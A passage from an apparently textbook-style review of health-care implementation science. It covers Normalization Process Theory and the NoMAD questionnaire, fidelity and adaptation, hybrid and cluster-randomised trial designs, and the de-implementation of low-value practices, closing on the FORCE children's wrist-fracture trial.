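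Joint research is also slow. Partners need time to build trust and agree on a question, and a manager who must decide on a budget within three months cannot wait. Supporters reply that one year, the length of the Canadian trial, may be too short to see the benefits. That could be true of a partnership that both sides want, but it is less convincing for brokers whose clients stop coming to meetings. A sensible compromise is to send out summaries for urgent decisions and keep partnerships for problems that recur every year.

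Critics also worry that researchers will lose their independence. A team that relies on one school district for its data and its next grant may avoid awkward questions or soften its conclusions. The partners can reduce this risk by publishing their analysis plan in advance, guaranteeing the researchers' right to publish and asking an outsider to check the results. None of these measures helps if the district refuses to let researchers study a subject. But a researcher with no links to the district would face the same refusal, and might never learn that the problem existed.

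Partners in a research project can have unequal power. Researchers usually hold the grant and managers control staff time, while patients and junior staff may join only after the others have settled the research question. *Let us be heard*, which discusses the care of newborns whose parents have an opioid use disorder, recommends that researchers set aside time to reflect on how social inequities affect their work. Reflection alone requires the stronger partners to give up little. Paying patients for their time and giving them a vote on the research question and the budget would shift more power to them.

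However, patients do not always want full partnership. The Knowledge-to-Action framework also allows different people to take on different phases, so a patient could help choose the question and comment on the final summary without attending every meeting in between.

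## Making a practice routine and keeping it in use

Few projects built on the Knowledge-to-Action cycle reach its last phase, sustaining use. Normalization Process Theory (NPT) is meant to explain why some new practices become part of everyday work and others never do. In *Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices*, May and Finch (2009) start by asking what work people must do to make a practice routine. They look at groups because a doctor who wants to adopt a practice can't do it alone when it also depends on nurses, managers and funding.

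### Four kinds of work

May and Finch name four kinds of work:

- *Coherence* is making sense of the practice. People work out how it differs from what they did before, what it asks of them and what it is worth.
- *Cognitive participation* is committing people to it. Someone has to start the practice, bring in others and persuade them that it is a proper part of their job.
- *Collective action* is doing it together. Staff have to fit the practice into their meetings with patients, share out the tasks, find the resources and keep trusting each other's work.
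- *Reflexive monitoring* is appraising it. People judge, formally or informally, whether the practice is worth the trouble, and may change it as a result.

All four can go on at once and affect one another, so they are not stages. They also have no end point, because in this theory a practice stays routine only while people keep putting effort into it.

May and Finch illustrate the theory with a service meant to diagnose skin conditions from digital photographs instead of face to face. Getting people to commit went fairly well. The service's supporters won over some colleagues with the chance to be first to show that it worked, and others with the promise of faster access to specialists for patients. Consultants could negotiate their part in it, but nurses often had no choice.

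Making sense of the service was harder. Staff had agreed that the photograph set the service apart, but once they began using the service, they found they lost what they used to learn from meeting the patient. The joint work had mixed results. Nurses felt that the service made better use of their skills, and trust between staff and patients held up. But doctors grew less confident in diagnosing from photographs, and the service added to the specialists' workload and complicated the clinics' funding. As staff appraised the service, doctors became more cautious about what they would diagnose from a photograph. The service never became a routine part of the clinics' work.

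Comparing sites with different results is more informative than studying a single failure. *Using Normalization Process Theory in feasibility studies and process evaluations* (May, Cummings and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a comparison by Røsstad and colleagues of six Norwegian municipalities that introduced a care pathway for older patients. All six expected the pathway to be useful, and in all six the staff's understanding of how to use it was mixed. Only two made its checklists part of their daily routines. Those two were also the only ones where leaders kept up their support, staff practised intensively with the checklists and managers adjusted working schedules. Enthusiasm at the start did not distinguish the sites, but with only six municipalities and so many differences between them, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

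### The NoMAD questionnaire

Finch, Girling and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the normalization of complex interventions*, turned the four kinds of work into a questionnaire called NoMAD. Staff say how much they agree with 20 statements about a named practice, such as "Sufficient resources are available to support" it. In three more questions, they rate from 0 to 10 how familiar the practice feels, whether it is a normal part of their work now and whether it will become one.

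The researchers started with 43 statements and tested them on staff at six sites, which were introducing changes as varied as a digital health record and a sports programme. They received 831 questionnaires, but 309 had no answers to any of the statements. At the five sites where the number of invitations was known, 35% of those invited responded.

The final 20 statements had a reliability coefficient of 0.89 as a single scale. The coefficients for the separate scales ranged from 0.81 for cognitive participation down to 0.65 for reflexive monitoring, which is below the usual minimum of 0.7. Answers fitted the theory's four-part structure acceptably, but the test was lenient because the researchers had chosen the 20 statements using the same answers and adjusted the statistical model after an earlier version fell just short. The total score correlated at 0.48 with the feeling that the practice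 was already normal and at 0.58 with the expectation that it would become so. These correlations may also be inflated, since the researchers had considered such correlations when choosing which statements to keep.

Reliability has sometimes been lower in other studies. *Ready for Prime Time*, a small study of personal health records, found a reliability coefficient of only 0.60 for the whole questionnaire. Finch and colleagues do not prescribe a way of scoring NoMAD, partly because the same answer can be a good or bad sign. A practice that "differs from usual ways of working" may appeal to staff in one place and put them off in another.

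NoMAD may be most useful for tracking one project over time. In *The implementation and validation of the NoMAD*, Lamarche, Clark and colleagues (2022) gave it to health care teams at seven sites in Ontario six times in a year, and sent each site a summary in traffic-light colours. Staff can rate a practice highly even if it has not become routine. In *A mixed-methods multi-site case study of a person-centred intervention for constant observation*, hospital staff caring for people with dementia mostly agreed with the favourable statements, but their median rating of the practice as a normal part of their work was 6 out of 10 after six or seven weeks, and still 6 about five weeks later. Only 20 staff answered both times.

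### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

May and colleagues reviewed 108 studies that used NPT and concluded that it could explain the outcome in all but one. The reviewers, who include the theory's developers, count this as a success. A sceptic could object, as with COM-B, that hardly any result could prove such a theory wrong. A researcher who knows that a service failed will look for confusion among the staff and will probably find some, but there was also confusion in the two Norwegian municipalities where the checklists became routine.

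Researchers seldom use normalisation process theory (NPT) early enough for their results to prove it wrong. Williams, Lennox and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting translation of research evidence into practice*, found 42 studies that had used NPT in connection with randomised trials, but only five had used it from the design stage. May and Finch do not claim "absolute predictive power" for the theory, because chance and conflict affect every project, but they argue that it should be possible to estimate how likely a practice is to become routine.

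*Testing normalization process theory in a randomized trial of mental health clinics* (Williams, Choy-Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested this in clinics in three American states that were introducing measurement-based care for young patients. Before each session, the patient or a caregiver fills in an online symptom questionnaire, and the therapist gets a report with a green, yellow or red alert showing whether the patient is improving as expected. The researchers randomly assigned 21 clinics to receive either training and technical help alone or the same support plus LOCI, a year of training and coaching for the clinics' leaders.

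Six months after LOCI ended, 144 clinicians at 19 of the clinics completed NoMAD. Scores were about one standard deviation higher in the LOCI clinics, a large difference. For the next 16 months, the software recorded whether each clinic had used the system at all that month. In the first month, a clinic with a high score (at the 75th percentile) was about three times as likely to be using the system as one with a low score (at the 25th). By the last month, it was almost 16 times as likely. The rate for high-scoring clinics stayed at about 50%, so the ratios imply that the rate for low-scoring clinics fell from about 17% to 3%.

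This is much better evidence than an explanation after the event, because the scores were collected first and the software counted usage. But the survey took place well over a year after the first training, when some clinics had probably stopped using the system already. Their staff would give low ratings, and a clinic that has stopped is unlikely to start again. Williams and colleagues adjusted for clinic size and for LOCI, but not for how much each clinic was using the system at the time of the survey, so a manager might have learned as much from the previous month's usage figures. The random assignment shows that coaching leaders raises NoMAD scores, but not that raising the scores keeps a practice going.

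### The components of fidelity

Whether a clinic uses a system is a crude measure, because its therapists may never read the reports. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll et al., 2007) divides fidelity, or adherence to the designers' plan, into four parts. The table applies them to an invented clinic whose treatment lasts six months.

| Part of adherence | What it covers | Invented clinic |
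|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the intended people receive the intervention | 70% of young patients take part |
| Duration | Whether it goes on for as long as planned | They stop after two of the six months |
| Frequency | Whether it happens as often as planned | They fill in the questionnaire at every second session |
| Content | Whether staff deliver the active ingredients | Therapists read 60% of the reports |

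The clinic could truthfully report that 70% of its patients take part. But if sessions are spread evenly, therapists read an up-to-date report for only 0.70 × 2/6 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 7% of the sessions in which they should have had one. Fidelity was also low in the American trial, where the average for each young patient was 23% in the clinics with LOCI and 3% in the others.

Carroll and colleagues list four further factors that can raise or lower adherence: how complex the intervention is, how much help staff get, how well they deliver it and how participants respond. *A modified theoretical framework to assess implementation fidelity* summarises older accounts that counted the last two as dimensions of fidelity itself. Treating them as influences helps a manager find the cause of a problem. If reports are missing because a teenager is tired of questionnaires, the remedy may be a shorter questionnaire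 instead of more training for the therapists.

### Exact delivery or adaptation

Those who favour exact delivery argue that a trial supports only the version it tested. A clinic that shortens the course, drops the homework and lets untrained staff run the sessions can no longer use the trial as evidence that its patients will benefit. They can also cite several reviews that, according to *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, have associated higher fidelity with better effects.

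Supporters of adaptation reply that no clinic has the same patients, staff and budget as the trial. A programme in a language its patients do not speak will fail even if staff follow the manual exactly. Staff also change programmes whether or not the designers allow it, so a ban may only lead them to hide the changes.

Comparing clinics that adapt a programme with clinics that do not can easily mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose 50% of patients recover in well-staffed clinics and 30% in short-staffed ones, whether or not the clinic adapts the programme. Short-staffed clinics are more likely to adapt it by skipping parts, so the clinics that adapt would have a lower average recovery rate even though adaptation had no effect.

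| Invented example | Well-staffed clinics (50% recover) | Short-staffed clinics (30% recover) | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the programme exactly | 15 | 5 | 45% |
| Adapt it | 5 | 15 | 35% |

The apparent 10-percentage-point benefit of exact delivery comes entirely from staffing. The bias can also favor adaptation if the most experienced therapists are the ones who feel free to adapt, because their skill will improve the results. A fair test would randomly assign clinics to the standard or the adapted version. Even then, the result would apply only to the adaptation tested, because changes such as translating a manual and halving the number of sessions have little in common.

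### Fixed functions and flexible forms

One proposed compromise is to keep an intervention's functions and let its forms vary. *Scaling Evidence-Based Interventions to Improve the Cardiovascular Health of People with Serious Mental Illness* describes core functions as the basic purposes of the change an intervention is meant to bring about. Forms are the activities that carry out those purposes, and clinics can fit them to local conditions. In a programme to prevent childhood obesity, described in *The core functions and forms paradigm throughout EPIS*, one function is to build parents' ability to coach their child socially, emotionally and academically, which many different activities could do. The designers wanted a list of functions that were all necessary, each with several forms that would be enough to fulfil it.

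The core function of measurement-based care is to warn the therapist in time when a patient is not improving. Suppose one clinic has a poor internet connection. Its patients fill in the questionnaire on paper, and a receptionist types in the answers and hands the therapist the report before the session. The form has changed, but the therapist still gets the warning in time. At a second clinic, therapists complain that they have no time to read reports, so the manager stops sending them and keeps the scores for a quarterly review. Patients still fill in the questionnaire before every session, but nobody learns that one of them is getting worse until it is too late to change the treatment.

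An inspector with a checklist might mark down the first clinic for using paper and give the second full marks for collecting every questionnaire online. The American trial's measure of use would also count both clinics as still using the system. Only someone who asked what the questionnaire was for would see that the second clinic had removed the active part.

Other cases are harder to judge. If a clinic used the questionnaire once a month instead of at every session, the warnings would still come, but later. Whether that matters depends on how fast patients deteriorate, which we can't determine by reasoning about functions.

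The compromise also depends on knowing what the core functions are. The obesity team chose its list by formal consensus, so the list reflects what experts believed was necessary. In *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2019), Monica Perez Jolles describes a different approach for patient-centred medical homes, a way of organising primary care that has had mixed results. Her team interviewed and shadowed staff and patients at three Californian health centres to find out what the model's features were for. Interviews and shadowing show what people are trying to achieve, but only a trial that leaves a component out can show whether patients need it.

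### Recording adaptations with FRAME

Whichever side is right, researchers can learn from adaptations only if someone records them. *The FRAME* (Wiltsey Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) revised an earlier recording system that had missed several aspects of a change and could not distinguish cultural adaptations from others. *Adaptations and modifications to the 15-method in Danish general practice* sets out all eight elements of FRAME. The table uses them to record the two invented changes.

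| FRAME element | Paper questionnaires | Reports withheld from therapists |
|---|---|---|
| When the change happened | Before the launch | During routine use |
| Planned or unplanned | Planned | Unplanned, in response to complaints |
| Who decided | Manager and therapists | Manager |
| What changed | The format of the questionnaire | The use of its results |
| Level of delivery | Whole clinic | Whole clinic |
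| Nature of the change | A small adjustment | Removal of a component |
| Consistent with fidelity? | Yes, the function remains | No, the function is lost |
| Reason | Poor internet connection | Lack of time |

The seventh element matters most for patients and is the easiest to get wrong, because the people who made the change often judge it themselves. *Examining cultural adaptations of the savvy caregiver program for Korean American caregivers* records 32 changes to a programme for people looking after a relative with dementia. The team made 20 of them at least partly to keep participants engaged, and classified all 32 as consistent with fidelity. That classification may be correct, but such a record does not compare the adapted programme with the original, so it cannot show whether the changes helped. The judgement is more convincing when a team names the core component in advance. *Using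 the Framework for Reporting Adaptation and Modifications-Expanded (FRAME)*, on an HIV prevention programme in Zambia, gives the example of more communication about sex between girls or young women and their female caregivers, which an outsider could check for after the changes.

### After the support ends

When an implementation strategy ends, both the use of a practice and its benefit may fall. Trained staff leave, and their successors learn from colleagues who have forgotten much of the training. Grants run out, and managers move on to other projects. In the American trial, use declined in all but the high-scoring clinics, even though clinics had free software and technical help until the study ended. Benefit can shrink even where use continues, if staff gradually drop the demanding parts or extend the practice to patients who have less to gain.

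Many researchers treat such losses as normal. They expect a "voltage drop", in which an intervention brings less benefit at each step from a controlled trial to ordinary use, and they assume that "program drift", or departure from the manual, reduces the benefit further. On this view, an intervention works best at the end of its trial, and later support can at most slow the decline.

Chambers, Glasgow and Stange (2013), in *The dynamic sustainability framework*, reject both assumptions because they discourage people from improving care. Their framework covers how well an intervention fits the setting that delivers it and the wider system of policies and population around that setting. All three change over time, so an unchanging practice will fit less and less well. Chambers and colleagues want organisations to keep refining interventions as conditions change. *Toward the sustainability of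 health interventions implemented in sub-Saharan Africa* points out that regular assessment should also help organisations recognise and stop interventions that bring no benefit.

The framework changes what outside agencies should do after a launch. *An initial typology of approaches used by policy and practice agencies* describes "dynamic" support, in which an agency keeps looking for ways to improve a practice and adjusts its help to match. For the talking therapy, a health service might check recovery rates every six months and rewrite the sessions that patients most often miss. A service worried about drift would instead send inspectors to check that therapists follow the original manual.

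The American results are compatible with a modest version of either view. Decline was common but not inevitable, since the high-scoring clinics held steady. The results do not show that refining a practice raises its benefit, because the researchers tracked use of the system, not improvements to it. One risk of the Dynamic Sustainability Framework is that a manager could withhold reports from therapists and call the change a refinement. Only data on patients' outcomes would reveal the mistake. Collecting those data takes time and money, and regular measurement was the practice that staff in these clinics were giving up.

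How much decline researchers find depends heavily on what they count as continued use.

| Setting | What counted as continued use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American project on depression care | The clinic carried on after the funding ended | 10 of 11 clinics |
| American youth clinics with high NoMAD scores (Williams and colleagues) | At least one patient used the system that month | About 50% throughout 16 months |
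| American youth clinics with low NoMAD scores (Williams and colleagues) | The same | About 17%, falling to 3% |

The first two definitions are generous. The youth clinics had treated an average of 388 young people in the year before the trial. A clinic of that size that used the system with one new patient each month would reach 12 patients in a year, or 3%, and would still count as sustaining the practice every month. Williams and colleagues chose this threshold because the clinics varied so much in size that any higher number would have been arbitrary. Measuring the share of eligible patients would have avoided that problem and distinguished clinics where the practice was routine from those where only one therapist used it.

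## Testing an intervention and its implementation in one trial

Counting the clinics that still use a questionnaire does not show whether it helps their patients. Researchers have usually studied benefit first and use later, in separate studies. An efficacy trial tests whether an intervention can work under tightly controlled conditions, often with patients who are much alike. An effectiveness trial then tests it with a wider range of patients in ordinary clinics. Finally, implementation research tests ways of getting people to use the intervention.

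This sequence is slow. If each study took five years to fund, run and publish, the third result would appear 15 years after the start. Researchers also discover practical problems late. Suppose a talking therapy needs a quiet room for 90 minutes, and the researchers rent rooms for both of their trials. They would learn only in the implementation study that most clinics have no such room, ten years after the designers could have shortened the sessions.

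Curran, Bauer and colleagues (2012), in *Effectiveness-implementation Hybrid Designs*, proposed studying effectiveness and implementation together, partly because it would be faster. They also argued that ordinary effectiveness trials can make an intervention look worse than it is, because staff get little help delivering it. *An introduction to implementation science for the non-specialist* adds that implementation researchers have reason to measure health, because many studies have shown that better care processes do not always improve it.

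### The three types of hybrid study

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers test | The intervention | The intervention and the implementation strategy | The implementation strategy |
| What they also observe | Barriers, and the views of staff and patients | Often barriers and readiness | Patients' results |
| Whom they usually randomise | Patients | Patients, clinics or both | Clinicians, clinics or larger units |
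| Evidence that the intervention works | Limited or mixed | Fairly strong, but perhaps from other patients or settings | Strong, or incomplete where adoption is going ahead anyway |
| Pressure to adopt it | None needed | Some momentum | Strong encouragement or an official mandate |

Curran and colleagues require all three types of trial to use a plausible intervention with minimal risk and at least indirect evidence, meaning trials in a related group of patients. The risk includes losing any adequate treatment that the new one replaces. One of their examples, a depression programme for HIV clinics, had strong evidence from primary care but had not been trialled in HIV clinics, and the health service was already keen to adopt it. The researchers therefore ran a type 2 trial, randomising patients to test the programme while trying out an implementation strategy in the same three clinics.

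In *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies*, Curran, Landes and colleagues (2022) replaced the term "hybrid design" with "hybrid study". The type shows which question matters most, but researchers still have to choose a design, such as a randomised trial or an observational study. Under the revised guidance, researchers also consider how much the intervention needs adapting, how well they understand the barriers, and whether they have a strategy ready to test. A proven therapy that needs no changes would suit a type 3 study if a strategy were ready. If the designers had to rewrite it for teenagers, they would need new evidence that it works, so a type 1 or 2 study would suit it better.

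The ideal type 2 study randomises people to the intervention and organisations to the strategy, but Curran and colleagues report that few do both. Most either randomise patients while using one strategy everywhere, or give every site both the intervention and the strategy and compare results before and after. Neither design has a comparison group for the strategy, so neither gives firm evidence that the strategy helped.

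### Interviews alongside a trial of incentives

Curran and colleagues describe a type 1 study in which Hagedorn and colleagues randomised 330 veterans with alcohol or stimulant use disorders at two medical centres. One group earned incentives for urine tests that showed no drugs or alcohol. The main outcomes were the test results, treatment attendance and costs. The researchers also asked 25 patients, 26 staff and three managers about barriers to the scheme and whether it was likely to last.

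A conventional trial could show whether incentives reduced substance use, but not whether staff objected to rewarding patients or whether a manager would pay for the rewards once the grant ended. The added interviews cost little compared with the trial, though people's predictions about their future use of incentives are weaker evidence than observing whether they use them.

In *Hybrid type 1 effectiveness-implementation studies*, Baloh, Landes and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers can also interview people before a trial, while there is still time to change the intervention. They advise analysing interviews about how the intervention was delivered only after the trial is over. If the team acted on complaints halfway through, later patients would receive a different intervention from earlier ones. Baloh and colleagues see less value in a type 1 study when a new pill replaces a similar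 one, since doctors already know how to prescribe pills.

### Randomising both organisations and their clients

Garner, Gotham and colleagues (2020), in *The implementation and sustainment facilitation strategy improved implementation effectiveness and intervention effectiveness*, report one of the rare type 2 trials that randomised both organisations and clients. The intervention was a 20- to 30-minute conversation meant to motivate people with HIV to cut down on alcohol or drugs. The researchers assigned 19 HIV organisations to staff training with feedback and coaching, and 20 to the same support plus facilitation, monthly meetings between a facilitator, the trained staff and their managers. They then randomised 824 clients within these organisations to usual care with or without the conversation.

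Facilitation significantly improved the consistency and quality of delivery (p = 0.01). It did not make staff proficient sooner or raise the number of conversations in the six months after the main phase. It also appeared to make the conversation more effective at reducing the odds that clients used their main substance every day (odds ratio 0.11, p = 0.02). *Testing the incremental effectiveness of pay-for-performance to improve implementation* (Garner, Tueller and colleagues, 2024) later explained that the conversation significantly reduced daily use in organisations with facilitation but not in those with training alone.

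Researchers running a conventional effectiveness trial that only trained the staff might therefore have concluded that the conversation was useless. A conventional implementation trial would have shown that delivery improved, but not that clients benefited from it.

The result for clients is less certain than the result for delivery. The researchers measured five client outcomes and used a three-part statistical model, which gave them up to 15 chances to find a difference. If the tests were independent and facilitation had no effect, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower. Organisations with facilitation also enrolled about twice as many clients, who may have differed from the clients elsewhere. The trial aimed for 1,872 clients and reached 44% of its target, which shows how hard it is to answer both questions at once.

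### Paying staff to deliver an intervention

In the type 3 trial that followed, Garner and colleagues tested whether paying staff would get them to hold more of these conversations. They randomised 26 HIV organisations, with 87 staff and 341 clients. All the organisations received training and facilitation. In one group, staff also earned $10 per conversation and another $10 if the conversation scored at least 6 out of 12 for quality.

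| Outcome | Effect of payment, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 1.30 | Yes |
| Quality of conversations | 1.24 | No |
| Clients' anxiety | −1.54 | Yes |
| Days of substance use | No effect found | No |

Payment had no detectable effect on substance use, which the conversation was meant to reduce. If the trial had measured only delivery, payment would have looked like a clear success. The large fall in anxiety is hard to explain and needs confirming. The project also stopped early when its lead researcher changed jobs.

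The extra conversations may still have helped clients, despite the finding on substance use. The researchers followed clients who had received the conversation, with or without payment to staff. If paid staff had the conversation with 30 clients and unpaid staff with ten, and each client cut down equally, payment would triple the total benefit while the average result per client stayed the same. The trial also cannot show whether the conversation works, because it had no group of clients who went without it.

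In *Results of a multi-site pragmatic hybrid type 3 cluster randomized trial*, Spoelstra, Schueller and colleagues found a different mismatch in a programme for disabled and older adults. More facilitation did not change clinicians' attitudes or confidence, yet depression fell slightly more among the people they cared for (p = 0.04). No other outcome differed between the groups. Chance is a likely explanation, since the trial measured several outcomes and found no change in the clinicians that could explain the difference. Spoelstra and colleagues also doubt that facilitation affected the people receiving care.

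### Why researchers randomise whole clinics

Many implementation strategies act on a whole clinic. If a manager reviews therapists' work at a weekly meeting, for example, researchers cannot easily give the strategy to only half the therapists. Even when they can separate the two groups, the comparison group may pick up the new practice from colleagues. A cluster randomised trial avoids this contamination by randomising whole clinics or other groups instead of individuals.

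The drawback is that patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, since they share staff, routines and a neighbourhood. Each additional patient from the same clinic provides less information than a patient from another clinic would. The loss depends on the intracluster correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinics. With *m* patients per clinic, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC. Dividing the total number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide as much information.

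For 20 clinics with 50 patients each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 patients provide about as much statistical information as 290 independent patients. The table compares two ways of doubling the number of patients.

| Clinics | Patients per clinic | Total patients | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.45 | 290 |
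| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 5.95 | 336 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.45 | 580 |

Enrolling more patients at the same clinics adds little information. However many patients they enrol, 20 clinics with this ICC can never provide more information than 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 independent patients would. Adding clinics helps much more, but the researchers have to recruit each one and support its staff.

This limit can affect even a very large trial. In *Implementation of a Secure Firearm Storage Program in Pediatric Primary Care*, Beidas, Linn and colleagues (2024) analysed 47,307 children's check-ups at 30 American clinics. Doctors were supposed to talk briefly to parents about storing guns safely and offer them a free cable lock. All clinics had a prompt in the electronic record, and half also had a facilitator, who spent an average of 8.7 hours on each clinic over the year. Doctors recorded delivering both parts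 at 49% of check-ups in clinics with a facilitator and 22% in the others, a difference of 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14 to 41).

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed an ICC of 0.03. With an average of 1,577 check-ups per clinic, that gives a design effect of about 48, so the 47,307 check-ups would provide about as much information as 980 independent ones. A sample of that size would give a confidence interval of roughly 21 to 33 points. The published interval is more than twice as wide, probably because the clinics varied in size and differed from one another more than the researchers had expected.

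Randomising only 30 clinics can also leave the groups unbalanced. Black children accounted for 15% of check-ups in clinics with a facilitator and 28% in the others, although the researchers had balanced the groups on three other characteristics. The trial measured its outcome from doctors' records, and facilitators gave clinics feedback on those records, which may have improved record-keeping as well as care. The paper does not report whether parents locked up more guns, so it is unclear whether the extra delivery made children safer.

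### Stepped-wedge trials

Clinics may refuse to join a trial if they might never receive the strategy being tested. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the strategy and eventually receives it, usually in random order. This design suits a health service that intends to introduce a programme everywhere but cannot train all its staff at once.

The weakness is that most results without the strategy come from early in the trial, and most results with it come from later. If practice is improving anyway, that improvement can be mistaken for an effect of the strategy. In the invented example below, a national campaign raises referrals to the talking therapy by 5 percentage points every quarter, and the strategy has no effect. Bold marks the quarters in which a clinic has the strategy.

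| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20% | **25%** | **30%** | **35%** | **40%** |
| Clinic B | 20% | 25% | **30%** | **35%** | **40%** |
| Clinic C | 20% | 25% | 30% | **35%** | **40%** |
| Clinic D | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | **40%** |

The average referral rate is 25% without the strategy and 35% with it, so a simple comparison would make a useless strategy seem to add 10 points. Comparing clinics within the same quarter gives the correct answer of zero. But this correction assumes that the campaign affects every clinic equally. If the campaign reached clinic A first, the strategy would still seem to work. The first and last quarters can't be used for this comparison, because all the clinics are in the same condition.

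One reason to prefer a parallel trial, when clinics will accept one, is that both groups go through the same months and the same campaigns. *Balanced informational feedback as part of an implementation/deimplementation bundle* describes a team that moved towards this design. The team had planned to introduce a programme on antibiotic use at three veterans' medical centres, about three months apart and without randomisation, but later added eight centres that did not receive the programme to check whether practice was changing there too.

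### How much evidence should come first

Promoting an intervention too early can harm patients or take them off a treatment that works, as might have happened to COVID-19 patients whose doctors gave them ivermectin. It also makes the missing evidence harder to collect, since a health service that has trained all its clinics to use the intervention no longer has an untreated group for comparison. *Brief cognitive behavioral therapy in primary care* calls it premature to evaluate the implementation of an intervention that has no evidence behind it. Curran and colleagues likewise advise against a hybrid study if only expert opinion or a consensus guideline supports the intervention.

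Waiting for more evidence can also do harm. Many heart attack patients went without streptokinase, a drug that worked, while researchers kept testing it. Curran and colleagues accept that a health emergency may justify acting on incomplete evidence if someone has assessed the possible harms. They also see no need for more effectiveness data on an intervention, such as a vaccine, that has already worked well in many settings and populations.

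The main defence of early implementation research is that health services often adopt unproven practices because of pressure from patients, new laws or a wish to save money, and researchers can at least find out what happens. The American veterans' health service, for example, required its clinics to combine primary care with mental health care. Part of the model relied on care managers who handled all kinds of mental illness, although the evidence covered only managers who specialised in one disorder or a group of related ones. Kirchner and colleagues therefore collected patients' depression scores while testing a strategy for introducing the model.

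This defence depends on the study's ability to detect failure. The comparison clinics in Kirchner's trial were introducing the same model with less help, so similar depression scores in both groups could mean that the care managers helped everyone or no one. A delayed start would be a better test. In another study that Curran and colleagues describe, researchers randomised 122 veterans' facilities to receive support for a heart failure programme at once or six months later, and compared deaths and readmissions in the meantime. Such a comparison can show whether the programme helps patients if few of the waiting facilities adopt it on their own. A health service that cannot train everyone at once could decide who goes first by lottery and get this evidence at little extra cost.

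## Getting practitioners to stop ineffective practices

A health service that adopts a practice before anyone has tested it properly may later have to give it up. De-implementation means reducing or stopping a practice that is ineffective, harmful or wasteful. Norton and Chambers (2020), in *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions*, describe four forms of it:

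- *Remove*: stop the practice entirely, as when a regulator takes a drug off the market.
- *Replace*: swap it for something better, such as treating new back pain with physiotherapy first instead of opioids.
- *Reduce*: do it less often or less intensively, such as screening every five years instead of every three.
- *Restrict*: limit it to certain patients, staff or places, such as screening only people at high risk.

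### Useless practices and overused ones

Some practices help nobody. Others help certain patients, but practitioners use them on many more. Researchers can identify a useless practice with a good trial or a review of several. Norton and Chambers distinguish four kinds of practice: those that good studies have found ineffective, those where a better study has contradicted an earlier one, those with evenly mixed evidence, and those nobody has studied. The case for stopping is weakest for untested practices, since some of them may work.

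Overuse is harder to identify because the same act can be right for one patient and wrong for another. A urine culture can guide treatment when a patient has signs of infection, but *Beyond implementation* gives testing patients without symptoms as an example of overuse. To count unnecessary tests, researchers need to know why each patient was tested, and insurance claims often do not show this. *Choosing Wisely Campaign* describes a study that applied 26 measures of low-value care to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The study found that 42% of patients had received at least one low-value service by broad criteria, compared with 25% by strict criteria. A broad measure might count every scan for back pain, including scans for suspected cancer, while a strict one might count only scans of patients with no recorded warning signs and so miss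 some unnecessary scans.

Levinson and Leis write in *Improving healthcare value* (2022) that most unnecessary care involves practices that are appropriate for some patients. A hospital can ban a useless practice, but banning an overused one would harm the patients who need it.

### A bandage instead of a splint

A torus fracture is a slight buckling of a child's bone that heals quickly. Torus fractures of the wrist lead to about 60,000 visits a year to British emergency departments. The usual treatment has been a plaster cast or a rigid splint, often followed by a clinic appointment. *Immobilisation of torus fractures of the wrist in children (FORCE)* (Perry, Achten and colleagues, 2022) tested a simpler treatment at 23 hospitals, randomly assigning 965 children either to rigid support with the hospital's usual follow-up or to the offer of a soft bandage and immediate discharge.

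Three days later, average pain was 3.21 out of 10 in the bandage group and 3.14 in the rigid support group. The researchers had decided to call the treatments equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay within one point either way. It ran from 0.37 points in favour of rigid support to 0.17 in favour of the bandage, so the treatments met that criterion. No child in either group developed a worse deformity.

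Parents' wishes influenced the trial from the start. The body that writes British treatment guidelines had asked for a trial of no treatment, but the families advising the researchers insisted that a bandage be offered. The full report, *Offer of a bandage versus rigid immobilisation in 4- to 15-year-olds* (Perry, Achten and Knight, 2022), says that 252 families refused to take part because they wanted rigid support, and only four because they wanted a bandage.

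*Can you FORCE research implementation?* (Jenkins, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) surveyed clinicians in a network of children's emergency departments in the UK and Ireland. Of the 113 who completed the survey, two (1.8%) said they had offered a bandage or no treatment before the trial, and 61 (54.0%) said they did so now. The other 52 used splints, and nobody still used plaster casts, which 16 had used before.

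The survey counted clinicians and does not report what share of hospitals changed. The share of all clinicians who changed may well be below 54%. Only 13% of the people on the mailing list replied, and they described their own practice, partly from memory. They came from 47 of the network's 76 departments, including, by the survey's count, all 23 trial hospitals. Of the clinicians who had worked on the trial, 72% followed its findings, compared with 48% of those who had not (p = 0.02). Working on the trial may have convinced people, or the trial may have attracted those who already doubted the need for splints.

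The 54% also includes 19 clinicians who offered no treatment. The trial did not test that option directly, because 94% of the children in the bandage group left the emergency department wearing a bandage. Only 37% of the clinicians offered a bandage. Even so, a move from almost nobody to about half within roughly four years of publication is fast compared with the 15 years that Khan and colleagues found for cancer practices.

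The trial team had also produced an animated video, a template for a treatment pathway, an infographic and a leaflet for parents in eight languages. Jenkins and colleagues call such tools one of the key drivers of the change. Their reason is that clinicians who used the tools were much more likely to follow the trial's findings than those who knew of the tools but did not use them. This comparison covers only the 61 clinicians who had heard of the tools. Subtracting their figures from the totals gives the figures for everyone else.

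| Clinicians | Number | Followed the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the tools and used them | 39 | 31 (79%) |
| Knew of the tools but did not use them | 22 | 4 (18%) |
| Did not know of the tools | 52 | 26 (50%) |

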